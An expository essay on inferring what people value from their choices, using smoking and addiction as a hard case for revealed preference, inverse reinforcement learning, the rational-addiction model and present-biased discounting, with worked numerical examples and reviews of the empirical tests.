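# Addiction, present bias and the inference of preferences from behaviour

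## Reading wants from choices: the background

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from what they do. Economists have practised it since the 1930s, chiefly to understand consumers. Computer scientists took it up around 2000, partly in the hope of building machines that could serve people's goals without anyone first writing those goals down as a formula. A "value learner" is any program that estimates what a person values from a record of their behaviour.

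Addiction is a hard case for inferring preferences from choices. A person can smoke every day while regretting it and wishing to stop. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use this example to motivate *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They point out that a model could predict the smoking well and still fail to identify what the smoker values.

### Preference as choice

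Economists before Paul Samuelson had explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them, which nobody knew how to measure. In 1938, Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states (*Preferences*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). This approach is called revealed preference. In the consumer version, described in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026), a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals something about how she ranks the two.

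Under the simplest general definition, option X is at least as good as option Y for a person if they pick X from some set of options that also contains Y. X is strictly better if, in addition, they never pick Y when X is available. This works well for someone who always makes the same choice, but badly for someone who drinks coffee on most mornings and tea on a few. Each drink then counts as at least as good as the other, so the definition treats the person as indifferent, whether they had twenty-nine coffees and one tea or fifteen of each. Inferring preferences from how often people choose each option therefore requires more than this definition.

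Some economists take the definition literally. Hausman (2012) quotes Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's statement that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. On that reading, the regretful smoker smokes, so he prefers smoking, and his regret is irrelevant. Mentalists, including the philosopher Hausman, answer that preferences are states of mind, while choices are actions that depend on beliefs as well as preferences. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, used there for another purpose, illustrates the role of beliefs. A guest stays for tea when the alternative is going home. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the guest leaves in a hurry. The offer has changed what the guest believes about the friend, without making tea itself worse than going home.

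Anyone who builds a value learner has to agree with the mentalists at least this far, because value learning treats choices as evidence of preferences, and evidence can mislead.

### The inverse problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much it is worth. (Economists call this a utility function.) *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) reverses the task by starting with behaviour and looking for the reward function it would serve. Both this problem and the methods that address it are called inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL.

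Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains the word "inverse" by what the data lack. The observer has a log of situations, actions and the situations that followed. The log might come from physicians choosing treatments or from pilots flying a helicopter. Nowhere does it contain a reward. The observer has to supply a choice rule, an assumption about how reward produces behaviour, and then reason backwards:

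behaviour + choice rule → reward function

Without assuming a choice rule, we can't infer anything about a person's wants from their behaviour. Someone who walks past the bakery every morning might dislike bread, might love it and be on a diet, or might not know the bakery is there. Each explanation pairs a different reward with a different account of how the person chooses. Even a fixed choice rule may not be enough. Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour, and their main difficulty was that a large set of reward functions fits any such behaviour. A reward function that assigns zero to everything fits all behaviour, because it makes every option equally good.

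Economists had arrived at the same problem earlier, under the name of structural estimation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and conclude that they share one mathematical framework and differ mostly in methods and purpose. They also explain that an observer would want the reward function because it allows predictions about circumstances nobody has observed yet, while a program that copies the behaviour works only in circumstances like those in the record. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Evans and colleagues add, in their slides for the paper on inconsistent agents, that people act on preferences they could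 never report as quantities, so asking them cannot fully replace observing their behaviour.

Rawat and Rust also discuss Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish preferences from car ownership and trading under that tax, simulated other tax rates, and found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off. They measured "better off" by the preferences that the model recovered from behaviour. Few people would object to this measure for cars, but applied to cigarettes it would count a smoker's purchases as a benefit to the smoker, which regretful smokers deny.

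### Discounting and the Boltzmann rule

Two further pieces complete the standard choice rule. One concerns time. A cigarette pays off now and costs later, so a model needs some way to weigh outcomes at different dates. The usual way is exponential discounting, which Samuelson proposed in 1937: a reward t periods away counts for δ to the power t of its full size, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9 a year, a reward of 10 three years off is worth 10 × 0.729, or 7.29, today. The value of an action is the sum of everything it leads to, discounted in this way:

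value = r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one period later, and so on.

Exponential discounting is the only form of discounting under which plans never change merely because time passes. Suppose someone with δ = 0.9 can have 10 in year five or 12 in year six. Today the options are worth 5.90 and 6.38, so the person plans to wait. In year five they are worth 10 and 10.8. Both values have grown by the same factor, so the person still prefers to wait.

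People often don't behave like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days to one apple in 50. No value of δ fits both preferences, because the first requires two apples multiplied by δ to be worth less than one apple, and the second requires them to be worth more. Economists explain such reversals by present bias, an extra weight on whatever is immediate.

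Samuelson wrote of his exponential discounting formula that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed". A value learner built on that formula nonetheless makes this connection.

The remaining piece concerns error. Nobody chooses with perfect consistency, so a rule that always picks the most valuable action would collide with almost any real record. The common remedy is the Boltzmann rule, also known as softmax or logit. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(α × value), where α is a number that measures choice precision. With two options A and B:

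P(A) = exp(α × value of A) / [exp(α × value of A) + exp(α × value of B)]

Suppose coffee has a value of 2 and tea a value of 1. If α = 1, the two exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the probability of choosing coffee is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73 per cent, which is roughly 22 mornings in 30. If α = 3, the probability rises to 95 per cent. At α = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either drink, and as α grows without limit the probability of coffee approaches 100 per cent. For a given α, only the difference between the two values affects the result, so values of 102 and 101 would give the same percentages.

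An observer can infer preferences by running the rule backwards. If an observer counts 22 coffees and 8 teas, the odds are 2.75 to 1, and the rule sets the natural logarithm of those odds, 1.01, equal to α times the gap in value. If the observer assumes α = 1, coffee is worth about 1 more than tea. If the observer assumes α = 3, it is worth only about 0.34 more. The observer cannot tell from the counts alone whether the person likes coffee a lot but chooses carelessly, or likes it a little and chooses carefully.

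The two disciplines interpret the same formula differently. Daniel McFadden developed the economists' version for single choices in the 1970s, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. It assumes that people always choose what is best for them at that moment, but partly for temporary, private reasons that the observer cannot see. Much of the IRL literature instead models a person who gains something from varying their behaviour. Kang proves that, with the units suitably fixed, the two models generate identical data, so no amount of observation could tell them apart. Evans and colleagues call α a noise parameter and treat the randomness as a departure from the best choice. On their reading, an occasional tea is a mistake, whereas on the economists' reading the person wanted tea that morning. The difference matters little for hot drinks but a good deal when the unusual choice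 involves a drug.

### Addiction, reinforcement and tolerance

Coffee and tea were easy because each morning's choice was independent of the others. Addictive consumption depends on past consumption. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1988) call a person potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads the person to consume more of it later. This definition involves only quantities over time. They connect it with two regularities that studies of harmful addictions usually find. Reinforcement means that greater consumption today raises consumption in the future. Tolerance means that a given amount satisfies less when past consumption has been greater. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, an economic study of adults from a US health survey, also covers withdrawal, the discomfort that follows when an addicted person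 cuts down.

Reinforcement and tolerance are compatible because someone may smoke more even as smoking satisfies them less. The choice depends on the difference between smoking and not smoking, and heavy past smoking can make both worse but make a day without cigarettes worse by more.

Becker and Murphy apply their definition of addiction broadly, to work, music, television and religion as well as alcohol and cocaine. They treat addiction as a relation between a person and a good, so jogging is addictive to some people and not to others. The definition does not depend on regret, so it fits a contented smoker with no wish to stop as well as one who has tried to stop every January for ten years. The more immediate problem for a value learner is that a cigarette has no fixed reward. Its value on the twentieth day depends on the person's smoking over the previous nineteen, and a learner that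 assigns "smoking" a single number ignores that history.

### Four senses of wanting a cigarette

"She wants a cigarette" can mean at least four things, and much of the argument over addiction comes from people switching between these meanings.

To say that a smoker wants a cigarette can mean four things. It can mean that she chooses to smoke one when she could have abstained, which is the sense that revealed preference captures. It can mean that she craves one, and the craving can be strong even on a day when she does not smoke. It can mean that she enjoys smoking. Tolerance reduces this pleasure without necessarily reducing the craving, and the two appear to depend on partly separate processes in the brain. Finally, it can mean that she endorses her smoking on reflection and would not want it to be otherwise.

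The last sense owes most to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* describes an unwilling addict. As a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare explains, the addict has conflicting desires to take the drug and not to take it. He also has a desire about those desires, because he wants the second to be the one that moves him. Rostbøll stresses that hating the addiction does not remove the desire for the drug, since without that desire he would not be an addict. When he gives in, he can say that what moves him is "a force other than his own", in Frankfurt's words as quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College.

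Frankfurt contrasts this person with a "wanton" addict, who has the same two conflicting desires but no preference about which wins. If the drug won on the same days for each of them, their behaviour would match, and a program that observed only that behaviour would have to infer the same preferences for both.

### Thirty days

In a made-up example, a value learner receives a record of a person who could choose to smoke or abstain each day for 30 days. The person smoked on 26 of them.

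The record covers only choosing, not the other three senses. It could belong to a contented smoker who skipped four days because of a cold, or to someone who set out on the first morning to quit, managed four days in all, and sees the other 26 as failures. What reward function should a value learner attribute to this person, and what would it have to assume about how the person chooses in order to infer it?

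## Addiction as an optimal plan: the rational-addiction model

One answer is that the person in the 30-day record made no mistake. They knew what smoking would do to them, weighed that against what it was worth to them, and smoked. Becker and Murphy turned this answer into a model in 1988, and it became the standard way for economists to analyse cigarettes and similar goods. They hold that addictions, even strong ones, are usually rational, meaning only that the person has fixed tastes and follows one consistent plan to maximise utility over a lifetime.

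The rational-addiction model is the most convenient theory of addiction for building a value learner. It keeps the standard assumption that people choose optimally with exponential discounting, and puts everything specific to cigarettes in the reward function.

### Utility that depends on the past

In the model, a person's utility at any moment depends on other goods y, on consumption c of the addictive good, and on a consumption stock S:

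utility now = U(y, c, S)

The stock is a running total of past consumption that fades. Each year it gains whatever the person consumes and loses a fraction d of what was already there:

change in S = c − d × S

Suppose d is 0.1 a year. The stock of someone who smokes 300 packs a year climbs towards 3,000 packs, where the yearly loss of a tenth equals the 300 packs added. If they stop, about half the stock is gone after seven years. In the full version of the model, people can also spend money to make the stock fade faster, and they spend more when the stock is larger.

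The model represents tolerance and reinforcement through this stock. A larger S lowers a smoker's utility (U_S is negative) and can lower earnings too, but it raises the extra utility from one more unit of c (U_cS is positive).

The person then chooses a lifetime path of smoking and other spending that maximises total discounted utility, within the limits of what they can earn and borrow. They discount future utility exponentially at a rate σ, the rate of time preference. A σ of 0.1 a year corresponds to a δ of about 0.9.

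### The full price of a cigarette

A smoker who follows this plan compares the pleasure of a cigarette with its full price, which is the shop price plus the money value of the harm that the cigarette will do later. Take a cigarette whose after-effects cost the smoker utility at a rate of 1 a year to begin with. The after-effects fade at d = 0.1 and the smoker discounts them at σ = 0.1, so the future harm adds up to

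1 / (σ + d) = 1 / 0.2 = 5

If the cigarette gives an enjoyment of 6 after subtracting its price, the person smokes it. A more patient person with σ = 0.05 puts the same lung damage at 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7, and doesn't smoke it. Someone with σ = 0.3, who also faces the same damage, puts it at 2.5 and would smoke for much less enjoyment.

Becker and Murphy count jogging and religion as beneficial addictions. The later effects of these addictions lower their full price, because each session brings benefits for years. Becker and Murphy conclude that drug addicts and alcoholics tend to be present-oriented, while joggers and religious people tend to be future-oriented.

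### When one cigarette leads to another

A person who smokes because a cigarette is worth its full price is not necessarily addicted under Becker and Murphy's definition. Smoking now must also increase smoking later, which depends on how a larger stock of past smoking affects the next decision.

Suppose the stock is one unit higher than it would have been. The pleasure of another cigarette rises by U_cS. Its full price also rises, because each unit added to the stock does more harm than the one before (U_SS is negative). This extra harm starts at −U_SS a year and then shrinks, because the extra unit of old stock and the trace left by the new cigarette each fade at rate d, and the smoker discounts the future at rate σ. Added up over the future, the rise in the full price is −U_SS / (σ + 2d).

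The person smokes more if the pleasure has risen by more than the price:

(σ + 2d) × U_cS > −U_SS

This is the condition for adjacent complementarity. Here U_cS and U_SS are derivatives of a utility function that already accounts for the stock's effect on earnings and the best use of the remaining money. A positive U_cS is necessary but not sufficient, because a smoker who finds cigarettes more and more tempting may still cut down if the harm rises faster.

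If U_cS is 2, U_SS is −0.5, d is 0.1 and σ is 0.1, the left side is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. This exceeds 0.5, so past smoking leads to more smoking and the person is potentially addicted. For a more patient person with the same tastes but σ = 0.02, the left side is 0.44 and the condition fails. A larger stock makes this person smoke less, because they give more weight to the rising harm.

A short life expectancy can have the same effect as impatience. Someone who does not discount the future but expects to live five more years behaves roughly like someone with σ = 1/5. Old people should therefore be more prone to harmful addictions, other things being equal. Becker and Murphy add that other things are not equal, because old people are less healthy and people with strong harmful addictions are less likely to reach old age.

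Becker and Murphy place no upper limit on σ, the rate at which a person discounts the future. As σ grows, the weight given to a cigarette's future harm shrinks towards zero, so even a person who ignores that harm entirely fits their definition of rational.

### Tipping points, cold turkey and binges

The stock stays constant when consumption exactly replaces what fades. Suppose a smoker has a stock of 1,000 packs, of which a tenth fades each year (d = 0.1), and smokes 100 packs a year. Whether the smoker stays near this point depends on how strongly the stock drives consumption.

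If each extra pack of stock adds 0.05 packs to yearly smoking, a smoker whose stock drifts up to 1,100 packs smokes 105 and loses 110, so the stock falls back. If each extra pack adds 0.15, the same smoker smokes 115 packs and loses 110, so the stock keeps rising. A smoker whose stock drifts down to 900 smokes 85 packs and loses 90, so the stock keeps falling, perhaps until the smoker abstains. With this stronger effect, 1,000 is an unstable steady state because any drift away from it grows. The stronger the addiction, the more likely the steady state is to be unstable.

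The tipping point would explain why most people smoke either a good deal or nothing, with few consistent light smokers. It also gives short-lived events lasting effects. Someone under great stress for a year may smoke enough to pass the tipping point and remain a smoker long after the stress ends. Becker and Murphy apply this to American soldiers who took drugs in Vietnam. Most stopped after returning home, but many did not, and others moved from drugs to alcohol.

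When complementarity is stronger still, the best level of consumption jumps at the critical stock. Slightly above that stock, the best plan is to smoke heavily for years, and heavy smoking later makes it worth smoking heavily now. Slightly below it, the best plan is to quit soon, which makes smoking now hardly worthwhile. In an example that Becker and Murphy solve in an appendix, the best choice at the critical stock is to consume either the maximum possible amount or nothing. A small event can therefore take a heavy smoker from full consumption to none at once, which is how they explain quitting cold turkey. The smoker accepts a large short-term loss in exchange for a larger long-term gain, and the explanation involves no failure of willpower.

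The model needs a second stock to explain binges. In the model's example of overeating, an appetite for food builds up quickly with eating and fades quickly, while body weight builds slowly and reduces the desire to eat. Eating rises with appetite until the person has gained enough weight to reduce it. Appetite then fades faster than weight, so the person keeps eating little until their weight is low enough for the cycle to restart. The person repeatedly overeats and diets while following a single plan.

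### The thirty days as a plan

According to the rational-addiction model, the person in the 30-day record smoked because each morning they valued the enjoyment of the cigarettes at 6 and the foreseen harm at 5. The four days without smoking need a separate explanation, such as a cold that made smoking less enjoyable.

Becker and Murphy argue that a rational addict may put off quitting while he looks for a less painful way to do it. He might attend a smoking clinic, find that it doesn't help, and then try chewing gum and jogging, which also fail. Becker and Murphy say such failures are to be expected when people don't know which method will suit them.

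Becker and Murphy see no difference between smokers who say they want to quit but can't and single people who say they want to marry but can't. In both cases, they argue, people will make the change once they find a way to raise its long-term benefits sufficiently above its short-term costs. Gordon Winston had objected that theories of this kind imply that addicts are happy, when real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because a death or a divorce has made them unhappy, and that taking the drug away would make them unhappier still.

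A learner that adopted this choice rule would therefore conclude that smoking's benefits outweigh its drawbacks both for the contented smoker with a cold and for the smoker who set out on the first morning to quit. It would interpret the second smoker's dismay at smoking on the other 26 days as a complaint about how hard it is to quit.

### Testing whether smokers look ahead

Any theory of habit predicts that smoking depends on past smoking, so evidence of habit does little to support this model in particular. Its distinctive prediction is that smoking also depends on expected future prices. If smokers learn that cigarettes will cost more next year, they expect to smoke less then. The stock they build up today is therefore worth less to them, so they should cut down now, before the price changes. A smoker who ignored the future would not cut down until the price rose.

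The 1988 article offered some informal evidence. Cigarette consumption per head had fallen by an estimated 34 per cent eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking and health in 1964. Among men aged 21 to 24, supposedly an impatient group, smoking rates fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975. These figures are strong evidence against the idea that smokers ignore distant consequences altogether. They don't show that anyone was carrying out a lifetime plan, and the article acknowledged that parental disapproval may have had a large effect on the young.

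Formal tests followed within a few years. Frank Chaloupka ran one in 1991, in the study of adults from a US health survey mentioned earlier. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy ran another in 1994, using cigarette sales and prices in the US states from 1955 to 1985. The usual equation has this form:

smoking this year = A × smoking last year + B × smoking next year + C × price this year + constant

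A positive A indicates reinforcement, and a positive B indicates that people look ahead. Next year's smoking can't go directly into the equation, because whatever makes people smoke heavily this year will probably still affect them next year. Becker, Grossman and Murphy used next year's price instead, in effect checking whether smoking falls in the year before a price rise. They found that it did, and most later studies of cigarettes and other substances had similar results.

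Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), doubted that this was evidence of planning. Smokers can react to next year's price only if they have some idea what it will be. Most of the change in cigarette prices within a state comes from taxes, and of 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996, legislatures enacted only 8 a year or more in advance. The data also recorded wholesalers' sales rather than smoking, and sales can rise before a tax increase because people stock up.

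Their most serious complaint was that next year's price can be linked to this year's smoking even if smokers have no foresight. High future prices will go with low present smoking if the states where smoking is falling fastest also happen to be raising prices, or if manufacturers respond to falling demand by charging more. In most other applications, economists who found a future price affecting present behaviour would conclude that something was wrong with their equation. Gruber and Köszegi repeated the 1994 analysis with data up to 1997 and found it fragile. When they allowed each state its own trend over time, or compared changes instead of levels, the sign reversed, so that a higher tax next year went with more smoking this year.

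They then designed a better test. From legislative histories, they collected the dates when states enacted tax increases and when the increases took effect. In 68 cases, at least one full month passed between the two dates, and the longest gap was seven months. During the gap, everyone could know about the price increase before it happened.

In November 1988, California announced that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then dropped to around 6. People were hoarding, which takes some foresight, but the sales figures don't show how much they were smoking.

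For smoking itself, they used US birth records, which from 1989 recorded whether the mother smoked and how much. With about 4 million births a year, they could estimate smoking for each state in each month. These women smoked less after a tax increase was announced but before it took effect. An announced price increase of 10 per cent went with a fall of about 1.8 per cent in cigarettes per woman, and about four-fifths of the effect remained when the analysis allowed each state its own trend. The estimate lies about 2.4 standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. They also checked whether shops had raised prices early and found that they hadn't (Alaska's rose by 4 cents in the quarter before a 70-cent tax increase, then by 88 cents). Boston newspapers carried no burst of anti-smoking advertising between the announcement and start of two Massachusetts tax increases.

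This is the best evidence that smokers look ahead, and it rules out pure myopia, at least among these women. It is less clear how far the result generalises, because someone about to give birth may be thinking about the future more than most smokers do. Reacting in October to a price that will rise in January is also much easier than weighing a cigarette against illness thirty years away, which the model requires people to do.

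People who look ahead also may not stick to their plans. Gruber and Köszegi built a version of the rational-addiction model with present-biased smokers. It predicted the same response to announced taxes as the original model, and they could not distinguish the two models with their data.

### Milk

In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (2004), the economists Auld and Grootendorst applied the usual equation to national consumption figures from Canada. They got the awkward result that milk, eggs and oranges also appeared to be rationally addictive, and milk more so than cigarettes.

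The likely explanation is that national consumption of almost anything changes slowly. If Canadians drink a lot of milk this year, they will probably drink a lot next year, so next year's figure helps to predict this year's even though nobody planned ahead. Auld and Grootendorst tested this by simulating consumers who were not addicted. The equation tended to classify them as rational addicts whenever consumption was strongly correlated from one year to the next. It also gave wrong results if even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand. Auld and Grootendorst concluded that such data will often be insufficient to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence.

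In 2017 Audrey Laporte and colleagues also pointed out that infinitely many consumption paths satisfy the usual equation. Consumption eventually explodes on all but one of them, which violates the assumptions behind the statistical methods.

Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, defend the theory by replacing the equation. They solve the model for the one path that settles down. On that path, smoking this year depends on smoking last year and on prices, including next year's price, and next year's smoking drops out. A good then passes as rationally addictive if last year's consumption raises this year's, a higher current price lowers it, and next year's price makes some difference. They tried this on the same Canadian data:

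| Good | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of next year's price (standard error) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 | −0.140 (0.015) | addictive |
| Milk | 0.772 | 0.285 (0.169) | not addictive |
| Eggs | 0.832 | 0.021 (0.050) | not addictive |
| Oranges | 0.751 | 0.136 (0.120) | not addictive |

The cigarette result looks solid, with an estimate about nine standard errors from zero. The results also imply that a permanent price rise of 10 per cent cuts smoking by about 2.3 per cent in the short run and 5.9 per cent in the long run. Becker and Murphy had predicted that the response would grow over time in this way.

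The finding that milk is not addictive is less reassuring than it seems, because it depends entirely on the imprecision of the estimate. The estimated effect of next year's price is twice as large for milk as for cigarettes. Its positive sign would not have ruled out addiction, since Dragone and Raggi accept an effect in either direction and read a positive one as a sign of stockpiling. With a longer record, the same estimate might have made milk count as addictive again. The Canadian series begin in the 1960s and come from a study published in 2004, so each good has at most about forty yearly observations, whereas Dragone and Raggi validated their method on simulations of 500 periods each.

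They concede that the older equation produces too many false positives to be a satisfactory test. The announced-tax study is therefore the strongest remaining evidence of foresight, but it can't distinguish a time-consistent planner from a present-biased one.

### Elster, Rogeberg and the replies

The economist Ole Rogeberg (also spelled Røgeberg) thinks this line of testing starts from a theory nobody should have taken seriously. In a letter that the statistician Andrew Gelman (2009) posted on his blog, Rogeberg responds "Yeah, right" to the theory, which he summarises as the claim that people inject growing amounts of heroin because they have worked out their future consumption and found that this is the best way to adjust their addiction stocks.

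In *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004), Rogeberg makes the charge more formally. He calls rational-addiction theories "empirically unfalsifiable" and says they rest on wildly inaccurate assumptions, which their supporters justify selectively with made-up stories. He attributes the theories' success partly to mathematics that few people relate to the real world, and partly to how persuasive a good story is.

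The charge of unfalsifiability has some force. The theory explains binges by adding a second stock, and failed attempts to quit by treating them as experiments with quitting methods. Even the test of foresight could not have refuted the theory, because a smoker with a very high σ ignores the future and still counts as rational. If the women in the birth records had not responded to announced taxes, a defender could have inferred that they were very impatient. The test could have refuted the more useful claim that ordinary smokers, with ordinary impatience, take the future into account, but it did not.

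The philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster points out that many addicts are ambivalent and want more self-control than they have, and he doubts that a single consistent set of preferences can represent this. *Getting hooked* (Elster and Skog, 1999) collects essays by philosophers, psychiatrists, neurobiologists, sociologists and economists. The contributors reject the popular view that addicts are victims of an irresistible compulsion, and argue that addicts make choices and respond to incentives. But they also reject Becker's view that addiction results from rational choice.

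Showing that smokers buy less when cigarettes cost more doesn't count against critics of the rational-addiction model who already accept that addicts respond to incentives. These critics dispute whether smokers respond as part of a plan that they endorse from beginning to end, and sales figures provide very little evidence about that.

Supporters of the theory can answer that a model need not describe what goes on in anyone's head. It may be enough that smokers behave as if they had solved the problem, in which case the strange assumptions are a compact way of summarising many facts. Rogeberg and Nordberg (2005), in *A defence of absurd theories in economics*, accept a version of this. They argue that a theory with plainly false assumptions can usefully summarise facts, so long as economists derive from it only what follows from those facts. This condition severely limits what economists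 can infer about preferences. The facts here are quantities and prices, which don't show that the smoker is better off smoking. That conclusion depends on assuming that the smoker chose well, which is one of the assumptions in dispute.

Researchers in the field seem to share some of the unease. *Rational addiction theory* (Melberg and Røgeberg, 2010) surveyed academics who had contributed to the literature. Most called the literature a success story that showed the power of economic reasoning, but they also considered the empirical evidence weak and disagreed about what sort of evidence would validate the theory.

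Røgeberg (2020), in *Addiction Classics*, describes the model as a standard tool that treats addictive behaviour as a subset of rational behaviour. That classification is hardest to defend when addicts deliberately remove their own options. Yuengert, an economist at Pepperdine University, grants the theory modest success but points out that it fails to explain this behaviour. In the model, having an unwanted cigarette does no harm because the person can leave it in the packet, so nobody following an optimal plan would pay to have the packet locked away.

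## Addiction as present bias

A smoker who pays to have their cigarettes locked away expects to change their mind about smoking tomorrow, which exponential discounting rules out. Present-bias models change the discounting in the rational-addiction model and keep most of the rest. Smokers still weigh pleasure against harm and look ahead, but they give extra weight to the immediate, so they abandon plans they sincerely made the night before.

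### Hyperbolic and β-δ discounting

Psychologists who study impatience usually describe it with a curve proposed by James Mazur. A reward of size A that arrives after a delay t has a present value of

A / (1 + kt)

where k measures how fast value falls with delay. This is hyperbolic discounting, and it can explain the person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days to one in 50. Suppose k is 2 a day. Two apples tomorrow are worth 2/3 of an apple now, so the person takes the one apple today. One apple in 50 days is worth 1/101, or 0.0099, and two apples in 51 days are worth 2/103, or 0.0194, so the person prefers to wait. A day's delay removes two-thirds of a reward's value if it starts today, and about 2 per cent if it starts 50 days from now.

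The hyperbolic curve is awkward in models with many periods. Economists mostly replace it with a simpler formula, which adds one number, β, to exponential discounting:

value = r₀ + β × (δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …)

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised this formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next, and David Laibson applied it in the 1990s to one person's choices over time. If β is 1, the formula is ordinary exponential discounting. If β is 0.5, everything in the future counts for half as much as it otherwise would. δ alone determines how patient the person is between any two future dates, and they change their mind only when a reward becomes immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, prefer "present-biased" to "hyperbolic" because the evidence for the change of mind is stronger than the evidence for any particular discount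 curve.

### The same cigarette, evening and morning

Suppose a cigarette gives an enjoyment of 6 when the person smokes it and causes harm of 10 later. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, so that present bias is the only kind of impatience in the example. The value of smoking, compared with abstaining, depends on when the smoker works it out:

| Point of view | Calculation | Value of smoking |
|---|---|---|
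| In the morning, about to smoke | 6 − 0.5 × 10 | +1 |
| The evening before | 0.5 × (6 − 10) | −2 |
| Over the long run, with no present bias | 6 − 10 | −4 |

In the evening, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so β shrinks both and the harm remains larger. By morning, the pleasure is immediate, so β shrinks only the harm.

If the person follows the Boltzmann rule with a choice precision α of 2, they smoke with probability exp(2) / [exp(2) + 1], or about 88 per cent. That is about 26 mornings in 30, which matches the 30-day record. If the same person made a binding choice the evening before, with the same precision, they would choose to smoke on about 2 per cent of days.

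The rational-addiction model explained the same record with a harm of 5 that the smoker counted in full. Here the harm is 10 and the smoker counts half of it, so the two smokers behave identically in the mornings.

Present bias doesn't make every cigarette a mistake. In this example, the person departs from their earlier plans only for cigarettes with an enjoyment between 5 and 10. Below 5 they don't smoke even when tempted, and above 10 they smoke as planned. A higher β narrows this range. Gruber and Köszegi judge from psychological experiments that β is usually above one-half, and they calculate that the weekly discount rates found for small rewards imply a β of at least 0.7. Someone with a β of 0.7 would put the harm at 7, so they would not smoke the cigarette in the example but would smoke one with an enjoyment of 8.

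### Naive, sophisticated and resolute smokers

Present-biased people respond to their bias differently depending on whether they foresee it. A naive person believes they will be patient from tomorrow onwards. The naive smoker in the example decides each evening not to smoke, fully expects to succeed, and smokes the next morning. They see no reason to buy a lock for the packet, because they don't expect to smoke.

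A sophisticated person predicts their own behaviour correctly. In the evening, the sophisticated smoker judges, like the naive smoker, that smoking tomorrow is worth −2, but knows that in the morning it will be worth +1. If each day's choice has no effect on the next, this knowledge doesn't help them abstain, and without outside help they smoke as often as the naive smoker. But they would give up as much as 2 units of enjoyment that evening to have the cigarettes out of reach. A penalty imposed at the moment of smoking would also work. For someone who chooses without error, any penalty above 1 is enough, and they would never incur it.

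A resolute person is as present-biased as the other two but sticks to the first plan they make. If the resolute smoker plans on the evening before the 30 days begin, every cigarette looks like a loss and they never smoke. If they plan on the first morning, with a cigarette in front of them, their best plan is to smoke that one and none on the other 29 days. O'Donoghue and Rabin use a nearly identical character, the committer, to measure how much of the damage comes from deciding afresh each time. In this example, by the long-run measure, someone who smokes 26 cigarettes loses 104, while the resolute smoker loses at most 4.

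Someone who breaks a plan 26 times in a month is unlikely to remain certain of keeping it. *Cigarette Taxes with Endogenous Addictiveness* (Calcott and Petkov, 2014) includes partial naivety, which lies between the extremes, in a model of smoking. Partially naive people know they will be tempted but overestimate their future β. A smoker who expects a β of 0.7 tomorrow predicts that smoking will be worth 6 − 7 = −1, and is as confident of abstaining as a fully naive smoker. A smoker who expects 0.55 predicts a temptation of 0.5, and so might agree to a penalty of 0.6 for smoking. The real temptation is 1, so they smoke and incur the penalty as well. People who underestimate the problem can therefore end up worse off than people who are unaware of it.

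### When smoking today changes tomorrow

Even without any lock or penalty, naive and sophisticated smokers behave differently once today's cigarette affects the next decision. O'Donoghue and Rabin study this in a simplified version of Becker and Murphy's model, where a person either takes the drug or refrains in each period. In their simplest case, a person is hooked if they took the drug in the previous period, and one period of abstinence cures them. Being hooked lowers utility by 3 if the person takes the drug again and by 12 if they refrain, with the extra 9 representing withdrawal. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the next period has a weight of 0.45 relative to the present.

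Suppose first that the drug's attraction is 1.7 in every period. A sophisticated person who expects to take it next period, whatever they do now, reasons that taking it today lowers next period's utility by only 3. That loss counts for 1.35 today, which is less than 1.7, so they take it. The same reasoning applies in every later period, so their prediction comes true. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this reasoning the pessimism effect. A naive person believes they will abstain from the next period on, so they expect taking the drug today to lower next period's utility by the full 12, which counts for 5.4. They refrain, and keep refraining, because they overestimate their willpower.

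Suppose the attraction is 8 in the first period, as it might be for a teenager among friends who smoke, and 1 in every period after that. The naive person compares 8 with 5.4 and starts, meaning to stop next time. In the next period, stopping brings an immediate loss of 12. Taking the drug once more and stopping afterwards brings a loss of 2 now (an attraction of 1 less the 3) plus 5.4, or 7.4. They put off quitting, and since the comparison is the same every time, they never quit.

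The sophisticated person foresees this. Starting would bring 8 now and a loss of 2 in every later period. Those losses add up to 20 as seen from the next period and count for 9 today, which is more than the gain of 8, so they never start. Their foresight helps here because refraining now leads them to refrain later, which O'Donoghue and Rabin call the incentive effect.

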